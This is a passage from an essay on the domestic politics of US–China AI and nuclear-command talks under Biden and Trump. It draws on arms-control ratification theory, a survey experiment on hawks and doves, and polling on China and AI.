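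Specialists may have faced a milder version of the same problem. In *Under Pressure*, a draft completed three weeks after the Lima meeting, Cerny and Truex (2024) studied how career worries affect what American foreign policy professionals say about China. They interviewed more than 50 people and surveyed nearly 500. They found a wide range of opinions, but many participants perceived what they called "hawkflation" or "groupthink", and roughly a quarter of those surveyed described professional pressure.

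Some specialists who liked the AI talks may therefore have kept quiet. But most of those who commented on Woodside and Geneva were mildly favorable, so the pressure cannot have been overwhelming. It may have mattered more for people hoping for a job in the next administration.

The United States and China still distrusted each other in 2026. A week before Xi came to Washington, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) described each country as seeing the other as the problem.

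### No vote and no concession

Members of Congress never had to vote on the AI talks or the Lima statement. By contrast, when the 2026 defense bill came before the Senate Armed Services Committee, senators had to decide whether to keep its ban on nuclear launch by machine.

Yet members of Congress often take positions on matters they don't vote on. Republicans in both chambers protested without a vote when the Commerce Department took the Chinese police institute off the Entity List. They could point to a specific concession in that case, whereas Biden gave up nothing in return for the AI talks or the nuclear statement.

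The explanation that best fits the record is that the steps involved neither a vote in Congress nor a US concession. A vote would have forced members of Congress to think about the agreement, and a concession would have given them a reason to speak about it unprompted. Trump's critics likewise focused on what he might concede over Taiwan.

### The price of a treaty

Research on arms control helps explain why these two absences matter. It starts from the saying that only Nixon could go to China. Because Richard Nixon had a long anti-communist record, Americans could assume he had good reasons for visiting Beijing in 1972. They might have suspected a president with a softer reputation of being too eager for a deal. Political scientists call leaders who favor confrontation hawks and those who favor compromise doves.

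Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, asked what it costs a dove to get an arms treaty approved. They used a mathematical model and compared pairs of real treaties. In the model, each politician values a level of military spending according to this formula:

U = (1 − m) + g × m / (m + r)

m is the share of the country's resources that goes to the military, and r is the same share for its rival. The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of what the two rivals are competing over, which depends on their relative military effort. g measures how much the politician cares about that competition, so hawks have a high g.

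Suppose both countries spend 0.4, and a treaty would cut each to 0.3. If both comply, everyone gains, because each country keeps half the prize and has 0.1 more to spend at home. But if the rival cheats and stays at 0.4, the American share falls from 0.50 to about 0.43. A dove with a g of 1 loses 0.07 from this and still comes out ahead because of the 0.1 gained at home, while a hawk with a g of 2 loses 0.14, which is more than that gain.

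A dovish president might sign the treaty even while expecting the rival to cheat. Most senators know less about the rival than the president does, so they cannot treat a dove's signature as evidence that the treaty is safe. A hawk's signature reassures them, because a hawk would not have signed a bad deal.

Doves can solve this problem by winning over a respected hawk in the Senate who understands the subject. That senator can ask for a concession in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Kreps and her coauthors call this concession the ratification premium. Other senators can trust the endorsement even though they know the president made a concession to get it, because an informed hawk would have demanded much more to support an unsafe treaty.

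New START is the clearest recent example in *No, Trump can't count on a hawk's advantage in making peace* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018), which explains that Obama secured approval by promising billions of dollars to modernize the nuclear arsenal. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator who led his party on the treaty, had made this a central demand. Even then, only 32 percent of the Republicans who voted supported the treaty. The Senate had approved George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia unanimously, without comparable spending promises.

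Kreps and her coauthors list fifteen major arms agreements since 1945. Republican presidents won approval for theirs more often than Democrats did, though the paper found no significant difference between the two. Republicans signed nine, and Congress approved all of them, with at least 88 percent support from each party. Democrats signed six. Four won approval, Jimmy Carter withdrew one, and the Senate rejected the other.

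The Lima statement did not change the American m in the model, so the formula's value stayed the same for hawks and doves, whether or not China kept its word. Biden did not need to trade anything for an endorsement, and hawks had no reason to fear that he was hiding a bad deal. The theory therefore predicts very little conflict over Lima, which is what happened.

Kreps and her coauthors also expect Democratic presidents to avoid seeking Senate approval when senators would demand a lot in return, as Obama did with the Iran nuclear deal. No Republican then has a stake in the result, and Trump abandoned the Iran deal easily. Biden could not sensibly have asked the Senate to ratify one sentence or a promise to hold talks, so there is no reason to think he was dodging a vote. Even so, no Republican senator had bargained over these steps or publicly vouched for them, and none had a reason to object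 when the talks lapsed.

### An experiment on making peace with China

Kreps and her coauthors studied senators, but Mattes and Weeks studied voters in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), and their main scenario involves China. They surveyed 1,200 American adults through the polling company YouGov in April and May 2017. YouGov matched the sample to the population by gender, age, race and education.

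Respondents read about an imaginary President Richards in 2027, when relations with China were very tense and the Arctic was a flash point. Some read that he was known as a hawk, and others that he was known as a dove. Mattes and Weeks assigned his party separately and at random to distinguish the effect of his reputation from that of his party. Half the respondents then read that he had withdrawn troops and canceled military exercises in the Arctic, and the other half that he had kept things as they were.

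Mattes and Weeks (2018) report that, compared with doing nothing, the conciliatory gesture raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dovish president and 12 for a hawkish one. They call this 23-point difference the hawk's advantage.

Respondents then learned how China had reacted. If China took advantage of the gesture, approval of both presidents fell, and the dove's fell further. If China responded in a friendly way, the hawk's approval rose, while the dove's still fell. Respondents had more trust in a hawk's judgment that the gesture served the national interest, and they saw a hawk who made peace as more moderate.

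In a November 2019 follow-up with 1,455 people recruited through the survey company Lucid, Mattes and Weeks varied the foreign leader's reputation. According to Good Authority's *Trump wants a deal with the Taliban* (2020), Americans were less willing to support reconciliation with a foreign hawk because they doubted that the other country would keep its promises. Many Americans probably see Xi as a hawk, so that doubt could reduce support for agreements with him under any U.S. president.

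The steps Biden took were unlikely to produce effects as large as the 12 or 35 points in the experiment. President Richards gave up a military position without getting a promise in return, whereas Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks and later affirmed a policy the United States already had. Everyone in the experiment also knew about the gesture, while most voters had probably never heard of the Lima statement. Any penalty to Biden was probably far too small for a poll to detect.

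The study is more useful for understanding politicians' choices. A Democratic president's advisers could reasonably fear that voters would punish any visible concession to China, even a successful one. That may be one reason officials lowered expectations before Geneva and Jake Sullivan insisted in Lima that the statement was not arms control.

### Did party matter more than the agreement?

Trump's return to office does little to show whether people judged the agreements by the president's party, because neither party had said enough about AI under Biden to have a position to reverse. Sanders, who said the most, took the same side under both presidents. On the summits as a whole, the parties did partly swap roles, with each warning that the other's president would concede too much to Xi.

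Voters were less partisan about AI than one might expect. About two weeks before the Woodside summit, Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. The AI Policy Institute's *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations* reports that 69 percent of voters and 64 percent of Republicans supported the order, while 15 percent of voters opposed it. The institute favors such rules, and respondents who had never heard of the order were likely to approve of its stated aims. Even so, Biden's association with the order did not turn most Republicans against it.

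In the two Maryland surveys, Republican support for making AI systems that affect people's lives pass a government test rose from 76 percent in early 2024 to 84 percent in summer 2025, while Democratic support fell from 88 to 81 percent. Support for government audits and for disclosing training data to the government shifted in the same way. Republicans may have been more comfortable giving powers to a government that Trump ran. They were not simply copying him, since his own AI plan opposed such regulation.

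These shifts are fairly small. The first survey covered registered voters and the second covered all adults, which could account for part of the change. Republican support for the weapons treaty barely moved, from 77 to 75 percent, while Democratic support dropped from 85 to 77 percent. If that drop is real, some Democrats may have become less willing to have Trump's government negotiate for them.

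Voters did not take sides on China according to the president's party. Kafura reports that in July 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing, 57 percent of Americans favored "friendly cooperation and engagement" with China. A large majority of Democrats did too, even though a Republican president was pursuing it. Of the Republicans who identified with Trump's political movement, 63 percent wanted to limit China's power instead. They may still have approved of his performance at the summits, but he had not persuaded them to prefer cooperation.

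Kreps and her coauthors had expected something like this. In 2018, when Trump was about to meet North Korea's leader, they warned that polarization might deny him the benefit Nixon had enjoyed. A president's popularity rises a lot only when the other party's voters rally to him, and many Democrats would disapprove of anything Trump did. They also thought voters might quickly forget a summit, noting that Obama's boost after the killing of Osama bin Laden had lasted only weeks.

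An Economist/YouGov (2026) poll of 1,623 citizens began the day after the Shenzhen meeting. YouGov's *Americans are divided about Trump's meeting with Xi and Putin* (2026) reports that 28 percent considered China an enemy, 32 percent unfriendly, and 21 percent friendly or an ally. Americans were divided about the meetings and showed no sign of rallying behind a hawk who had made peace.

It is also doubtful that Biden counts as a dove or Trump as a hawk. Biden tightened the chip controls and raised tariffs while seeking talks. Trump allowed Nvidia to sell better chips to China and hugged Xi in Shenzhen. Mattes and Weeks could give President Richards any reputation, but voters had formed their views of Biden and Trump over many years.

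### What else changed between Biden and Trump

The comparison is harder to interpret because much else changed, including Americans' opinion of China. The country's average rating rose from 26 in 2024 to 39 in 2026, with increases among both Republicans (20 to 31) and Democrats (29 to 45). Trump was therefore negotiating with a less unpopular country, and praising cooperation was less risky for a politician in 2026 than in 2024.

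Americans had also become more frightened of AI itself. A Politico poll in September 2026 found that 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). But respondents were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the American lead. An agreement with China to slow down could appeal to both groups, because slowing down would put the US at less of a disadvantage if China did the same, but neither Biden nor Trump had negotiated one.

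A Brookings Institution survey published in December found a similar division over China. According to EconoTimes' *Americans Agree on Avoiding Military Conflict With China, Poll Finds* (2026), Americans of all political views wanted to avoid military conflict. Democrats favored cooperation, while Republicans wanted the United States to keep its advantage. Human control of weapons suits both preferences because it lowers the risk of accidental war without requiring either country to fall behind.

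The agreements also differed. Trump's covered a channel for AI incidents and, according to Scott Bessent, all major military operations. China had new reasons to cooperate, because American AI models could now threaten its networks. If some experts welcomed Trump's steps slightly more warmly, any of these changes could be the reason, rather than his party or reputation.

Xi may even have preferred to deal with Trump. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, argues that foreign leaders like to negotiate with hawks from democracies, because hawks can win support for a deal at home. His main examples are two elected hawks who made peace with doves who did not answer to voters: Ronald Reagan with Mikhail Gorbachev, and Israel's Menachem Begin with Egypt's Anwar Sadat.

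Xi does not answer to voters, but he is hard to call a dove, so the comparison is only partial. Goldfien's argument would help explain why Trump got more than Biden did, but China's new fear of American AI explains it at least as well.

A better test of how much party matters may come soon. Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and from January their committee chairs will be able to call Bessent to testify about what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen. Members of both parties would then have to comment on an AI agreement with China, even without a vote.
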